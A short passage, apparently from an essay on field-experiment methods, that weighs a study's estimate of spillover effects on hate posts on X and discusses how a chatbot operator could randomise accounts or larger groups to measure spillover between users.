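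That is roughly twenty times the direct effect on participants' own hate posts, and it depends on the per-point effect holding over a wide range. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system amplified the change by showing posts to fewer people once those posts attracted less engagement. This is plausible, but they didn't observe the ranking system directly, so the 53% needs replication.

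Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so spillover is more likely to come from shared advice, shared accounts and people working together. An operator could assign all accounts that share an organisation or a payment method to the same arm. That would keep colleagues from passing requests to an exempt account, but it would leave fewer independent draws. It also wouldn't stop strangers from exchanging advice on a public forum. To measure that spillover, the operator would have to randomise larger groups, such as countries or language communities, and there are probably too few of those for a precise estimate.
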